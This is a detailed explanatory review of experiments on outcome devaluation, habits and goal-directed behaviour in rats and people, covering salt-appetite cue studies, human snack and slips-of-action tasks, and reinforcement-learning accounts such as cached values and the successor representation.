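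Rescorla's rats are harder to explain. After a single pairing of one food with illness, they performed the action that had earned that food less often, even though they had not tasted it again. Balleine and colleagues point out that his chambers had no flap, so pressing or pulling was the last action before the rat reached the food. On their account, he had measured an action that can change without another taste of the food, like opening the flap in their own experiments. This is plausible, but the experiments also differed in that Rescorla's rats were hungry rather than thirsty and had two actions to choose between in the test.

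### Why distance from the outcome matters

Balleine and colleagues consider several reasons why an action close to the reward might adjust without the rat tasting the food. One is that a rat might expect the food more clearly as it gets closer, so a change in the food's worth would affect its last action most. But tasting the food somewhere else reduced an earlier action, and it is unclear why tasting would sharpen the expectation attached to that action.

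Another possibility is that the two actions are linked to different features of the food. The action closest to the food would be linked to its most noticeable features, such as a strong taste, and the earlier action to less noticeable ones. Illness might immediately make only the noticeable features unpleasant. The others would become unpleasant when the rat tastes the food again and experiences all the features together, which would explain why it has to do so before it cuts back on the earlier action.

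The remaining explanation is that signals of food drive the last action, while the earlier one depends on the value the animal has learned to place on the food. Dickinson and Balleine described these two processes in 1994 in *Motivational control of goal directed action*. Signals motivate an animal according to whether the food suits its current need, even if it has never experienced the food in that state.

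Two other experiments support this explanation. In 2003 Corbit and Balleine found that a separately trained signal for food increased the later action in a sequence but not the earlier one. In 2001 Corbit, Muir and Balleine damaged different parts of the nucleus accumbens, a region in the lower part of the striatum. Damage to its outer shell stopped food signals from affecting how much rats worked but left the rats sensitive to devaluation. Damage to its core had the opposite effects. Both results would be hard to explain with a single process. But rats in the 2001 experiment lost interest in a food by eating their fill of it, so the experiment did not test whether they would need to taste the food after illness or a change in hunger.

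Byrnes proposes a related explanation, in which the brain makes both specific bodily predictions, such as salt on the tongue, and a general prediction that things will go well. The specific predictions fade when even a few seconds or a few distractions separate an action from its outcome, while the general prediction can begin much earlier. Innate circuits deep in the brain can register that a drink is good for a thirsty animal, but they receive only these predictions, not the animal's wider knowledge of what the lever does.

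A thirsty rat at the lever therefore has all the information it needs, but in two places. Its innate circuits respond to drinking when it is thirsty, and it has separately learned that pressing brings sugar water. When it drinks sugar water while thirsty, its general prediction comes to rate the thought of that drink as good in that state, which can then influence choices made further from the drink. Byrnes presents this framework as his own and doesn't try to prove it against the alternatives. Under this framework, an animal should respond correctly without tasting when a signal comes just before the outcome, as rats did when they were short of salt for the first time.

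## Salt-starved rats approach a cue they had learned to avoid

Rats had to drink sugar water while thirsty before thirst would make them work harder for it. In *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational “Wanting”*, Robinson and Berridge (2013) taught rats to avoid a cue for disgustingly salty water, then made them need salt for the first time in their lives. The rats approached the cue the first time they saw it again, without having tasted the salty water while they needed salt.

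This procedure is closer to a reward edit than devaluation by illness or satiety is, because Robinson and Berridge changed the rats' need for salt without letting them taste it in that new state before the test.

### The first encounter in a new state

Robinson and Berridge trained 12 rats, delivering liquids through a tube implanted in each rat's mouth because rats usually refuse to drink very salty water. The salt solution was 9 percent sodium chloride, about three times as salty as seawater, and it made the rats gape in disgust. Before each squirt of salt solution, a metal lever came out of the wall and a sound played. According to Byrnes, who consulted the paper's supplement, the lever and the sound lasted eight seconds, and the salt arrived the instant they stopped. A different lever and sound on the opposite side of the chamber came before sugar water, and a third lever was followed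 by nothing.

The liquids arrived whether or not the rats pressed a lever. Psychologists call this Pavlovian learning, in which an animal learns that a cue predicts an event and responds to the cue, even though its response doesn't affect whether the event happens.

After at least 50 pairings, the researchers tested the rats in their normal state on day 11. The rats approached and nibbled the sugar lever but turned away from the salt lever, and some pressed themselves against the opposite wall. The researchers then injected the rats with a diuretic and a hormone that together imitate the body's signals of severe salt loss. They chose this state because well-fed laboratory rats have normally never experienced it.

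On day 13 the researchers showed the rats the salt lever ten times with no liquid. The rats approached it the first time it appeared, and within a few seconds they were grasping, sniffing and nibbling it. They pressed it more than ten times as much as on any earlier day, and all of them stayed within 8 centimeters of it. They treated the sugar lever as before and still ignored the third lever, so the drugs had not simply made them more active. Robinson and Berridge acknowledge that nibbling the sugar lever may have taught the rats that a lever can be worth approaching, but that can't explain why they approached the salt lever and not the third one.

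A cached value couldn't have produced this result. If the salt lever had a cached value of −4 after training and the learning rate was 0.1, each appearance would have moved the value a tenth of the way toward 0, because nothing followed the lever during this part of the test. After ten appearances, the value would still have been about −1.4. It could never have risen above 0, and the rats were already approaching the lever before they had learned anything new.

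In the second half of the test, salt followed the lever again. The rats licked their lips and paws as they would for something sweet, about 40 times as often as they had on any earlier day. Tasting the salt did not make the lever more attractive, so the rats' first response had already been at full strength. More than 80 percent of the rats had licked this way in response to the lever alone, before they had tasted any salt while deprived of it.

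The researchers tested the rats again on day 18 without giving them salt, after the need had passed, and the lever had lost much of its attraction. This test is harder to interpret than the first because the rats had since tasted the strong solution as something pleasant and had been free to drink a weaker one while they recovered. That new experience may be why the lever became only partly repulsive again.

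Robinson and Berridge also measured Fos, a protein that neurons make after they have been active, in the brains of 21 other rats. They compared rats that saw the salt lever while short of salt with rats that were only short of salt, rats that tasted salt in that state, and rats in a normal state. Seeing the lever while short of salt raised Fos by more than 450 percent in the ventral tegmental area, which contains many of the brain's dopamine neurons, and by about 1,700 percent in one part of the nucleus accumbens. Salt shortage alone had a smaller effect in fewer places. The groups were small, and the increase in the orbitofrontal cortex, part of the front of the brain, was not statistically significant (p = 0.111).

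### Pressing a lever for salt

Earlier researchers had found that rats short of salt for the first time prefer a flavor they once tasted with it. *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience*, a 2009 paper by Zhang, Berridge and colleagues, reports that this holds even for bitter and sour flavors. Other rats returned to places where they had encountered salt. Robinson and Berridge point out that such rats might only have been looking for a way to relieve their distress. Gnawing a metal lever doesn't relieve that distress, so the gnawing is better evidence that the cue itself had become attractive.

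In 1968 Krieckhaus and Wolf found that rats short of salt pressed more on a lever associated with salt solution. This looks goal-directed, which would contradict the thirst experiments, but the rats may instead have been drawn to the lever as a signal for salt, as Robinson and Berridge's rats were.

Dickinson and Nicholas tried to separate these possibilities in four experiments, published in 1983 as *Irrelevant Incentive Learning during Instrumental Conditioning*. Thirsty rats learned to press a lever for a solution that contained sodium or for one that didn't. When the researchers later made them need salt and tested them without reward, the rats trained with sodium pressed faster than the others. Making the rats hungry or thirsty did not produce this difference, so the extra pressing depended on a need that the solution would satisfy.

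In the other experiments, the rats earned one solution by pressing and received the other for free. Sodium was in the earned solution for some rats and in the free one for others. If the rats were thinking about what their presses produced, those that earned sodium should have pressed more. Dickinson and Nicholas alternated the two solutions within a session in two experiments and between sessions in another, and found no convincing evidence of a difference.

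The new value had therefore attached mainly to something other than pressing, most likely the chamber, where every rat had tasted salt. Earning the salt could have had a small effect that escaped notice, but it can't explain most of the extra pressing. Byrnes adds that the rats pressed more if they had tasted the salt solution more often in training. He suggests that a chamber associated with salt makes a salt-starved rat eager to act, but not in any particular way, and that the rat presses the lever because it is the most obvious thing to act on, whether or not it ever produced salt.

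Robinson and Berridge cite later work by Dickinson in which rats did not pursue actions that would bring salt until they had tasted it while salt-starved. The thirst experiments gave the same result with sugar water, so salt is unlikely to be a special case that the brain handles without experience. Rats seem to need that experience before they pursue an action some distance from its outcome, but not before they approach a cue.

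### A model that evaluates cues

All three main explanations of the salt experiment assume that the rats had stored more than the fact that the lever was bad. They differ over what the rats stored and how the need for salt acted on it.

Dayan and Berridge (2014), in *Model-based and model-free Pavlovian reward learning*, argue that animals can use a form of model-based control for cues as well as for actions. The salt lever calls up a prediction of a salty taste, and the brain evaluates that taste according to the body's current state. Leaving out the discount for later rewards, the value of a cue s in bodily state m is

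V(s, m) = r(s, m) + Σ T(s, s′) r(s′, m) + …

Here T is the probability that s leads to s′, r is the reward value of each in state m, and the dots stand for later events. Because every reward depends on m, the value of the cue changes as soon as m does. A temporal-difference learner stores only the total for the old state, and the total for the new state can't be worked out from that alone.

The equation still needs a value for strong salt in a state the rat has never been in. The planner in the thirst experiments wouldn't have one, because it seemed to use estimates the rat had stored while consuming the outcome, and all of these rats' memories of strong salt were unpleasant. The evaluation must therefore come from a system that can respond to the idea of a salty taste without having learned its value. Dayan and Berridge acknowledge that nobody had yet worked out a full algorithm for this.

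An earlier formula from Berridge's group shows why a simple correction to cached values isn't enough. In one version, Zhang and colleagues calculate the current value of a cue as

Ṽ(s) = r + log κ + γV(s′)

where r is the learned reward, V(s′) is the cached value of what comes next, and κ represents the current bodily state. If the state is the same as in training, κ is 1 and log κ is 0, so nothing changes. Suppose r is −4 and V(s′) is 0. A κ of 100 would add 4.6, using natural logarithms, and the cue would become slightly attractive. Another version multiplies r by κ, which could strengthen an existing attraction, but a positive κ could never turn a repulsive cue into an attractive one.

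Either version reproduces the experiment only if κ applies to the salt lever and not to the sugar lever. Dayan and Berridge argue that the brain must therefore know which taste each lever predicts, and that this knowledge is already a simple model. They find independent evidence in blocking experiments. Once an animal has learned that one cue predicts a food, it usually learns little about a second cue added to the first. But if the food changes to a different but equally good one, the animal does learn about the second cue. It must therefore have learned that the first cue predicted a particular food, not just a certain amount of value.

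The model can be simple. Pavlov proposed that a cue comes to stand in for what it predicts by activating some of the same sensory areas of the brain. Pigeons, for example, peck a lit key differently depending on whether it signals food or water. But the substitution is never complete. When the sudden arrival of another rat signaled food, hungry rats approached and groomed that rat but didn't try to eat it.

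If the brain can evaluate cues in this way, it is unclear why it can't evaluate lever presses too. Dayan and Berridge mention an idea from Daw and colleagues, whose simulated agent used whichever controller was more certain. The planner may already have access to the outcome's new value but be uncertain about it because the bodily state is new. Habit then controls the action until the rat tastes the outcome, which makes the planner more certain. Responding to a cue involves less uncertainty because the brain doesn't have to judge whether an action will produce the outcome.

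There is also evidence for two separate mechanisms. Drugs that block dopamine receptors reduce the attraction of cues but leave incentive learning intact, and drugs that stimulate dopamine increase the attraction of cues. Dayan and Berridge leave the question open.

### A taste prediction read by innate circuits

In Byrnes's account, the rats' prediction of salt stayed the same when they became short of salt, but innate circuits in the hypothalamus and brainstem responded to it differently. The rats had learned to use the lever to predict the responses that salt triggers, such as salivation. The circuits discourage this prediction when the rat has plenty of salt and encourage it when the rat lacks salt. Genes supply this rule, because a shortage of salt can kill an animal before it learns by trial and error.

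This resembles Dayan and Berridge's proposal, since both combine a learned prediction of a taste with the current need. The disagreement is partly about terminology. Byrnes objects to calling the whole arrangement model-based because he would reserve that term for the cortex's learned knowledge of how the world works, and he considers an innate rule in the brainstem completely different.

The substantive difference is how far ahead the evaluation of a cue can extend. Dayan and Berridge leave this open, but Byrnes's explanation of the thirst experiments depends on specific bodily predictions fading within seconds. His account therefore predicts that if enough time passed between the lever and the salt, salt-starved rats would go on avoiding the lever. A delay would weaken learning on any theory, so researchers would first have to check that the rats still avoided the lever in their normal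 state.

Surgical evidence fits the idea that the crucial circuits lie below the cortex. Dayan and Berridge cite a 1982 study by Wirsig and Grill in which rats without a neocortex, the brain's outer layer, still adjusted what they had learned when they needed salt. *Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding*, a modelling paper, lists hindbrain areas and reward circuits among the regions whose response to the taste of sodium changes with need. These findings don't show that the brain uses Byrnes's division of labor, but both make it less likely that rats needed elaborate planning to respond to the lever.

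### Cached values with separate parts

In *Hedonic Loops and Taming RL*, Beren Millidge argues that the rats may not have needed a model. Animals become hungry and full again every day, and each change alters how much they value food. If only planning could adjust for these changes, he reasons, cached values would drive the animal toward things it no longer wanted much of the time, and such a resource-intensive system would be unlikely to have survived evolution. Insects also adjust to their needs without a cortex. Millidge concludes that there must be a form of model-free learning that lets an animal change its goals without retraining.

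He suggests that the brain keeps a separate value for each kind of reward, such as salt, food or water, and adds them up with weights that depend on the animal's needs. During training, the salt lever would acquire a large salt value and the sugar lever none. The salt lever's total would be negative as long as the weight on salt was negative, and would become positive once the injections reversed that weight. The rats would not need to learn anything new, and the sugar lever would keep its old value.

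Daily hunger is weaker support for this than Millidge suggests. A commenter on his essay asks why an ordinary learner couldn't treat an empty stomach as part of its situation and learn to seek food in that state. It could, if it had been hungry before. The salt experiment is better evidence because the rats had never been short of salt, so they couldn't have learned a separate set of values for that state. Another comment says the experiment is consistent with planning but that reweighting is more likely, because circuits below the cortex could control such a simple response.

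Temporal-difference learning passes each part of a value back from one step to the next, so reweighting the parts should also change the values of earlier steps. A rat that had learned to press a lever for sugar water should have a water value for pressing, and should press more as soon as it became thirsty, but Dickinson and Dawson's rats didn't. Salt-starved rats should also have pressed more if pressing had earned the salt, but Dickinson and Nicholas found no convincing sign of that. Millidge's account could still hold if the brain kept a separate value for each type of reward when valuing cues and places, but not when valuing actions. It would then explain why a chamber associated with salt made rats press more regardless of what the lever had produced.

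The three accounts also differ over how much detail the rats remember about the outcome. With separate values, a rat needs to know only how much salt to expect, so any two salty foods should be interchangeable. On Dayan and Berridge's account, the rat can also use other knowledge about the particular food, such as having learned elsewhere that it is spoiled.

### Had the rats needed salt before?

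Robinson and Berridge's argument depends on the rats never having been short of salt, but Byrnes questions whether anyone can be sure of that. The rats may occasionally have been slightly low on salt while growing up, and some of their ordinary feed probably tasted a little salty. They could have learned that saltiness is good when they are low on salt, and then applied this to a much stronger taste and a much stronger need. In that case, ordinary incentive learning before the experiment would explain why they approached the cue.

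Dickinson and Balleine explained the result with weak sugar water in the same way, but on their account the rats' earlier learning did not extend even to a stronger sugar solution. The rats in the salt experiment would have had to extend theirs from faintly salty feed to a solution that was three times as salty as the sea and had disgusted them at every encounter. Byrnes doesn't favor this explanation, but he thinks it is worth checking. Researchers could test it by raising one group of rats with plenty of salt at all times and another with occasional mild shortages. If the explanation is right, only the second group should approach the lever.

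Prior learning would be harder to rule out with other needs. Dayan and Berridge note that an animal eats the last mouthfuls of a meal when it is already fairly full, so it has probably learned something about what food is worth in that state.

### Cues for a food that has made the rat ill

When illness turns an animal against a food, the animal sometimes responds less to a cue for that food and sometimes responds as much as before. Dayan and Berridge report that the response to the cue is especially likely to persist after long training, as lever pressing is.

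In an experiment published in 2004, Peter Holland taught rats that a cue signaled a particular food and, separately, that an action earned it. Normally, such a cue makes a rat work harder for the same food, an effect called Pavlovian-to-instrumental transfer. Holland then devalued the food and tested the rats without giving them any. They put their heads into the food dish less often during the cue, so they had connected it with the devalued food. Yet the cue still made them work harder at the action that had earned that food.

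Other research found that devaluation does weaken this effect. The experiment described earlier, in which 14 rats drank their fill of sucrose or maltodextrin, was designed to study transfer, and the paper's title states that devaluation by satiety disrupted it. The studies differ in the type of reward, the amount of training and how the researchers reduced the food's value, so it isn't clear which difference matters.

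A cue that an animal has learned to associate directly with food usually loses its influence as soon as the food loses its value. The response to a second cue, which the animal has learned only as a predictor of the first, changes less. Researchers have suggested that the first cue brings the food to mind, while the second triggers a response directly. Similarly, in a sequence of actions, the last action before the food adjusts to the food's new value without the animal tasting it again, but earlier actions don't.

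Dayan and Berridge suggest an explanation for persistent responding that doesn't require a habit or a cached value. With long training, an animal's expectation of the food may become vaguer, so that the cue predicts something like tasty food rather than a particular pellet. They compare this to smelling cooking in the street and feeling hungry without knowing what is being cooked. An aversion to one pellet wouldn't affect this general expectation, even if the animal would refuse the pellet itself. If some responses depend on more detailed predictions than others, this could explain why Holland's rats avoided the food dish but still worked harder when the cue appeared.

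The drawback is that a planner with a vague enough prediction behaves almost exactly like an agent with cached values, as Dayan and Berridge recognize. They suggest telling the two apart by giving the subject relevant information in another setting. For example, a person who reads in a newspaper that street food in London is unhygienic may find its smell less tempting there, but reading the report couldn't change a cached value.

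They also suggest why salt need might work more reliably than illness. Illness adds a bad association to a food that already has many good ones, and the good and bad associations compete when a cue brings the food to mind. A change in need may act directly on the circuits that evaluate the food. If so, changes in need should generally alter the pull of cues at once, but an old maze experiment by Thistlethwaite shows that they don't always change where a rat goes. He trained rats extensively to find water when they were thirsty and then made them hungry. They kept going to the water and switched to the place with food only after they had eaten there while hungry.

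## People who learn that a prize has lost its value

A rat learns that a food has lost its value by eating it or falling ill, but a person can also be told. That makes human experiments quicker to run but harder to interpret, because people may misunderstand or disbelieve what they are told. The first experiment to report that overtraining produces habits in people stayed close to the rat procedure, with snacks instead of pellets.

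In *A specific role for posterior dorsolateral striatum in human habit learning*, Tricomi, Balleine and O'Doherty (2009) trained 31 volunteers to press keys for two snacks while they lay in a brain scanner. An abstract picture showed which snack they could earn, and only one key worked at a time. The snacks came on an interval schedule, the kind that readily produces habits in rats. Sixteen people trained for one day and 15 for three consecutive days. Everyone then ate one of the snacks until they no longer found it pleasant, and pressed the keys again without earning anything.

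People with one day of training pressed less for the snack they had tired of, while people with three days kept pressing for it. Activity also rose with practice in the posterior putamen, the human counterpart of the rat's dorsolateral striatum.

### Five attempts to produce a habit

Between 2011 and 2016, Sanne de Wit and colleagues tried five times to produce habits in people through extra training. *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* describes the experiments, the last two of which repeated Tricomi and colleagues' procedure in New York and Amsterdam.

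| People | What they worked for | How it lost its value | Practice compared | Did extra practice make people less sensitive? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 74 | Avoiding a shock | Experimenters disconnected the electrodes | 2 or 33 trials per cue | No |
| 72 | Avoiding a loud noise | Experimenters removed an earpiece | 4, 48 or 96 trials per cue | Not consistently |
| 43 | Points, shown as coins | Experimenters said the coins now cost points | 32 or 160 trials per cue | No |
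| 64 | M&Ms and Fritos | People ate their fill | About 1,900 or 8,600 presses | No |
| 51 | M&Ms and popcorn | People ate their fill | About 2,100 or 11,400 presses | No |

In every experiment, people responded less for the outcome that had lost its value. In the shock experiment, responses to the cue for the disconnected wrist fell by an average of 74 percentage points, compared with 2 points for the other wrist.

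The noise experiment came closest to showing an effect of practice. People with 48 trials per cue adjusted somewhat less than people with four (p = 0.028), but people with 96 trials, spread over two days, adjusted about as well as those with four. If practice had been building a habit, the 96-trial group should have adjusted least.

The coin experiment used a slips-of-action task, the most common way to devalue an outcome by instruction. People first learned by trial and error whether to press a left or right key for each of four logos, and each correct press earned a particular coin. The experimenters then announced a stock market crash. Before each block of the test, a screen showed all four coins for ten seconds with two of them crossed out. The logos then appeared for one second each, and people had to press only for those that led to a coin that was not crossed out. Pressing for a crossed-out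 coin counted as a slip and lost them points.

The reason for the time limit is that habits should be quicker than planning, so people in a hurry should make more slips. Yet people slipped no more often on logos they had practiced 160 times than on logos they had practiced 32 times. The data were about four times more likely if practice made no difference than if it did.

The two snack experiments gave similar odds. In Amsterdam, the three-day group cut its pressing for the devalued snack by 1.65 presses a second and the one-day group by 1.1, so the longer training didn't make people more rigid. The Amsterdam participants then took a fast version of the test in which they were told to respond only for the snack they preferred. Each picture appeared 27 times, and people pressed on average about 22 times for the snack they wanted and fewer than three times for the other. The length of training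 again made no difference.

### Why the first result may have differed

Tricomi and colleagues' volunteers trained in a noisy scanner, and stress might have made them rely more on habit. The instructions also differed. De Wit and colleagues reminded people at the start of every training day that they could stop pressing if they didn't want more of a snack, while Tricomi and colleagues told people this only on the first day. Their one-day group took the test within hours of hearing it, but their three-day group had heard it two days earlier. The difference between the groups could have come from how recently they had heard this rather than how often they had pressed.

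Vázquez-Millán and colleagues describe two later studies that also found no effect of training, one by Pool and colleagues at several sites and one by Gera and colleagues that again tested people in a scanner. The scanner alone therefore doesn't explain the original result. Tricomi and colleagues also used two keys for two snacks, an arrangement that tends to keep rats goal-directed, so that doesn't explain the result either. The original study had about 15 people in each group, so its result may have been due to chance.

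### People who still wanted the snack

Pool and colleagues proposed a different explanation for why extra training made no difference. Most individuals in their data had pressed about equally for both snacks, however much they had trained. They suggested that the task produces habits so readily that many people form one in a day, which leaves little for extra training to add. Gera and colleagues found a similar split and reached the same conclusion.

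Vázquez-Millán and colleagues object that even if people can form a habit in a day, three days should make it stronger, and a good test should detect that. They think many of the people who kept pressing still wanted the snack. Someone who is full knows that the experimenter won't force them to eat their winnings, so they may earn more for later. Others may stop eating early because they feel watched or want to go home. Some may press because they are bored. Average ratings of the snack fell after the meal, but some people's appetite may have hardly changed. In Gera and colleagues' own data, people whose liking for the snack fell less also looked more habitual.

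To test this, Vázquez-Millán and colleagues replaced the snacks with money and made one of the outcomes a loss. They trained 55 students for one day and 52 for three days. Extra training again had no effect, but this time most people adjusted their behavior. The few who didn't were more likely to have misunderstood the instructions. In an unplanned reanalysis of data from Pool's and Gera's studies, the researchers again found that people looked more habitual when the devaluation had worked less well.

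This is good evidence that weak devaluation inflates the number of apparent habits in the snack task, but weaker evidence that the students had no habits. Because they could lose money, the students had a reason to be careful and may have suppressed a habit they would have followed for a snack. Vázquez-Millán and colleagues accept that people can override habits in this way, and doubt that any test that leaves people free to think can measure habits.

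### Slips under time pressure

Hardwick and colleagues taught people which response to make to each cue, then changed some of the pairings. To limit the time people had to think, they asked them to respond in time with the last of four tones and showed the cue at varying moments before it. After four or 20 days of practice, people tended to make their old response if the cue appeared shortly before the last tone, but not if they had longer to prepare. Several laboratories have repeated the basic result.

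This test changes the rule rather than the prize, so it doesn't show whether time pressure would also bring out habits after devaluation. Rafei, Suddell and colleagues (2026), in *Does time pressure reveal habits?*, directly compared changing the rule with devaluing the prize. Participants played a character called Sam, who liked meeting people and being in nature. They learned whether Sam should phone or cycle to each of four organizations, and each correct choice earned points and a picture of a face or a landscape. Everyone trained for six days, with 1,440 trials in all.

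On the seventh day, 29 people learned that Sam was bored with one of the two kinds of picture, and had to avoid contacting the organizations that led to it. Another 28 learned that two of the organizations now preferred the other form of contact, and had to switch. In both tests, people had between 0.2 and 1.4 seconds to prepare.

The two tests gave different results, even though the training and time limits were the same. A person's apparent habits can therefore depend on whether the new situation calls for no response or a different one. Earlier studies suggest that practice may prepare a response without triggering it. People who must press a key quickly would then press the prepared one, while people who are allowed to do nothing could withhold the response. Du and Haith tested people after one day of practice and found much stronger signs of habit when they had to switch responses than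 when they had to withhold one. Extra practice led people to make responses they should have withheld, but only when the experimenters used pairings that people had learned long before, such as A with 1 and B with 2.

Other researchers look for a delay instead of an error, since a person who catches a slip in time may still respond more slowly. *The neural basis of habit formation measured in goal-directed response switching* trained 33 people for three days on which of two aliens liked which cookie, with more practice on some cookies than on others, then measured how much longer they took to respond when they had to switch responses. But Rafei and colleagues cite a study in which the same people took both this kind of test and the test with changed pairings. The two measures of habit were unrelated, so at least one of them probably measures something other than a general tendency to form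 habits.

### What one sentence can change

Telling people that an outcome has lost its value usually changes what they believe about it, not what they find rewarding. In *Exploring the link between anticipatory outcome encoding in the brain and goal-directed* (Stein, Ruge and colleagues, 2025), people played eight slot machines in a virtual casino. Each machine had one lever that paid out, always with the same kind of chip. The chips were marked with a house or a face, and the casino exchanged them for 10 or 100 virtual dollars. Each play cost five dollars. After 96 practice plays, the researchers told people that one kind of chip would be counterfeit in some blocks and the casino wouldn't exchange it.

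The players wanted money as much as before. The researchers told them to pull the other lever on any machine that gave counterfeit chips, to get the five dollars back. But the players had to remember for themselves which machines gave counterfeit chips, and a lever's cached value doesn't include which chip the lever brings.

Stein and colleagues scanned 59 people during the test and found activity in the left dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, near the front of the brain, that distinguished house chips from face chips before either appeared. People with a stronger signal in part of this area adjusted better to the counterfeit chips. This would be expected if people adjust by thinking ahead to the outcome, although Stein and colleagues call the finding preliminary.

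Of the 59 people, one did not respond on 13 of the 16 plays that led to counterfeit chips, and another did not respond on 15. The researchers excluded both from the analysis of these plays because they had probably misunderstood the instruction to use the other lever. In a slips-of-action task, not responding on these plays would have counted as nearly perfect performance.

If a sentence can change a person's plan, it might also change their immediate feelings. Melnikoff and Kurdi (2025) tested this in *Model-based algorithms shape automatic evaluative processing* by measuring the quick evaluations people make without deliberating. They used the Implicit Association Test, which compares how quickly people sort things when, for example, pinecones share a key with good words and when pinecones share a key with bad words.

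Earlier work had suggested that automatic evaluations are model-free. People learned that choosing one fictional group led to a shape that earned points and choosing another led to a shape that lost points. The experimenters then swapped which shape earned points and which lost them. People understood the change, but their automatic preference for the first group stayed the same. Melnikoff and Kurdi repeated this with 751 people and found the same result. They argue that people had come to see the first group as morally better, and that a swap made when neither group was present gave them no reason to revise that judgment. People did rate the first group as more moral, but the difference was tiny, so the evidence for this explanation is weak.

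Their next experiment is more convincing because it involved no groups to judge. The 989 participants chose pinecones or seeds to power a machine that gave a piglet food or water. Either the food or the water made the piglet grow, and the biggest piglet would win a prize. After 20 rounds, some people learned that the next prize would go to the smallest piglet. They watched the piglet get food and water again, with a message on whether each result was now desirable, but saw no pinecones or seeds until the test. Their automatic preference for the fuel that had made the piglet grow was 0.22 on the test's scale, compared with 0.38 for people whose goal stayed the same. The preference fell by about as much in a group that learned instead that food and water had swapped effects.

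Melnikoff and Kurdi then used a different measure with 832 more people. They flashed a picture of pinecones or seeds for 75 milliseconds and asked people how pleasant they found the abstract painting that followed. The preference fell from 0.21 to 0.03 in both groups that had learned of a change.

Melnikoff and Kurdi conclude from these results that a model of the game shaped people's automatic reactions, rather than that model-free values can change quickly. They accept that model-free values normally change slowly, through repeated experience, except when something turns out to belong to a different category. If a wine you took for a Chardonnay turns out to be a Riesling, your model-free evaluation of it switches at once to the one you have built up for Rieslings. Nothing in the piglet game moved the pinecones into a new category, so this exception doesn't apply. The model may have shaped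 people's reactions directly, or it may have retrained cached values offline, as in Dyna, and their experiments don't distinguish between these possibilities.

The exception doesn't explain the casino players' behavior either. When they learned that a chip was counterfeit, they might have instantly valued it as little as other worthless tokens. But they had to choose a lever, and the lever's value would change only if they connected it with the chip.

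The automatic preference did not reverse in either piglet experiment, although the other fuel had become the better choice. Some of the old value seems to have remained after the plan changed. The players had practiced for only 20 rounds, and the researchers measured their feelings rather than a trained movement. Someone who has practiced a key press thousands of times might be slower to change it when the goal changes.

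### What a failed test measures

To adjust after devaluation, a person has to know which action earns which outcome. In *Distributed activity in the human posterior putamen distinguishes goal-directed from habitual control*, Johri, Kluen and colleagues (2026) examined this in people who swiped left or right for gold and silver coins, one of which then lost its value. The first 108 healthy participants formed two clusters. One group of 55 swiped almost entirely for the coin that was still valuable, and the researchers classified them as goal-directed. The other 53 swiped about equally for both coins and were classified as habitual.

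Afterwards, the researchers asked participants which swipe had earned which coin. People who knew were much more likely to be in the goal-directed group (p = 0.003). A habit should depend on knowing which swipe went with which cue, but that knowledge didn't predict who was in the habitual group (p = 0.70). The habitual group had also responded more slowly in training, so some of its members may have learned less about the task rather than formed a stronger habit.

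Misunderstanding the devaluation is a less likely explanation. Before the test, the researchers let people choose freely between the two coins and excluded the few who didn't clearly prefer the valuable one. The brain data also suggest a real difference in how people were responding. A computer program using only activity in the left posterior putamen during training could tell the groups apart 63 percent of the time, when guessing would be right about half the time. It also did better than chance in 36 new healthy people and in 55 psychiatric patients. This modest success is consistent with habit, but putamen activity could also differ between people who are learning the task well and people who are not.

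Poor knowledge can't explain every slip. In de Wit and colleagues' shock and noise experiments, everyone could say afterwards which response and outcome went with each cue. Yet in the noise experiment, people still responded to about a tenth of the cues for the earpiece that the experimenters had removed. Some may have pressed the pedal as a precaution, since an unnecessary press had no penalty and most people were only fairly sure that the cue was harmless.

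In people, the test therefore seems to measure mainly how well they plan. De Wit and colleagues point to two studies that gave the same people a devaluation test and the choice task that separates model-based from model-free control. People who relied more on model-based control adjusted better to devaluation, but reliance on model-free control was unrelated to how well they adjusted. The same may be true in obsessive-compulsive disorder, a condition in which people feel driven to repeat certain actions. Patients make more slips than other people, and in one study their slips were related to poor knowledge of what each response earned, not to how well they knew which response went with each cue. They may have ordinary habits but more trouble overriding them.

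These results don't rule out habits in people, because laboratory training may have been too short to form them. In a diary study that de Wit and colleagues cite, people took 66 days on average to form a new habit, with a range from 18 to 254. In a field experiment, people who said they had a strong habit of eating popcorn at the cinema ate stale popcorn there, but the same habit didn't predict how much stale popcorn people ate in a meeting room. Bouton's rats also kept pressing for a devalued food in the chamber where they had practiced and pressed less elsewhere. But the rats got no pellets during the test, whereas the people in the cinema could taste that the popcorn was stale.

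## Storing expected outcomes separately from their rewards

The casino players in Stein and colleagues' study switched levers to avoid counterfeit chips, seemingly by thinking ahead to the chip. An agent could switch just as quickly without thinking ahead if it stored which outcomes each lever leads to, separately from what those outcomes are worth. A cached value combines the two into one number, so a change in an outcome's worth affects it only when the agent repeats the action or replays it offline.

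In 1993 Dayan proposed a record of this kind, called the successor representation. It is a table with a row for each situation and a column for each situation that might come later. Each entry is the number of times the agent expects to visit the later situation, with distant visits counting for less. Carvalho and colleagues define the entry for a later situation z, starting from s, as

M(s, z) = E[I(s₁ = z) + γI(s₂ = z) + γ²I(s₃ = z) + …]

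Here I is 1 if the agent is in z at that step and 0 if it isn't. The value of s is then

V(s) = Σ M(s, z) R(z)

where the sum covers every later situation. This gives the same value as adding up the rewards step by step, but the agent counts the visits in advance and brings in the rewards only when it needs a value.

The agent can learn the table by temporal-difference learning, with visits in place of rewards. After a step from s to s′, it changes every entry in the row for s:

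M(s, z) ← M(s, z) + α[I(s′ = z) + γM(s′, z) − M(s, z)]

where α is the learning rate. A cached value has one error to correct at each step, while the table has one for every column. *Predictive representations can link model-based reinforcement learning to model-free mechanisms* (2017) argues on these grounds that choices that look like planning may come from much the same computations as model-free learning.

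### A table for the lever

In the earlier lever example, a pellet is worth 10 and grooming is worth 2. Suppose the agent keeps a row of expected outcomes for each action. After long training, the row for pressing has a 1 under "pellet", and the row for grooming has a 1 under "groomed", so pressing is worth 1 × 10. When the agent eats pellets away from the lever and falls ill, it sets R(pellet) to 0. Pressing is now worth 1 × 0, and the agent grooms the next time it sees the lever. Adding a walk to the tray makes no difference, because the row for pressing already includes the pellet at the end of the walk. The agent with cached values needed 16 worthless pellets to switch to grooming without the walk and 29 with it.

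This agent would pass the devaluation test. It also has both things a goal-directed action requires, knowledge of what the action brings and a current estimate of what that is worth. A drop in pressing during an extinction test therefore shows that a rat connects the lever with the pellet, but not that it worked through the steps between them. The table alone doesn't explain why an overtrained rat keeps pressing after devaluation, since more practice would only make its entries more accurate. Something else must be controlling the rat's choice.

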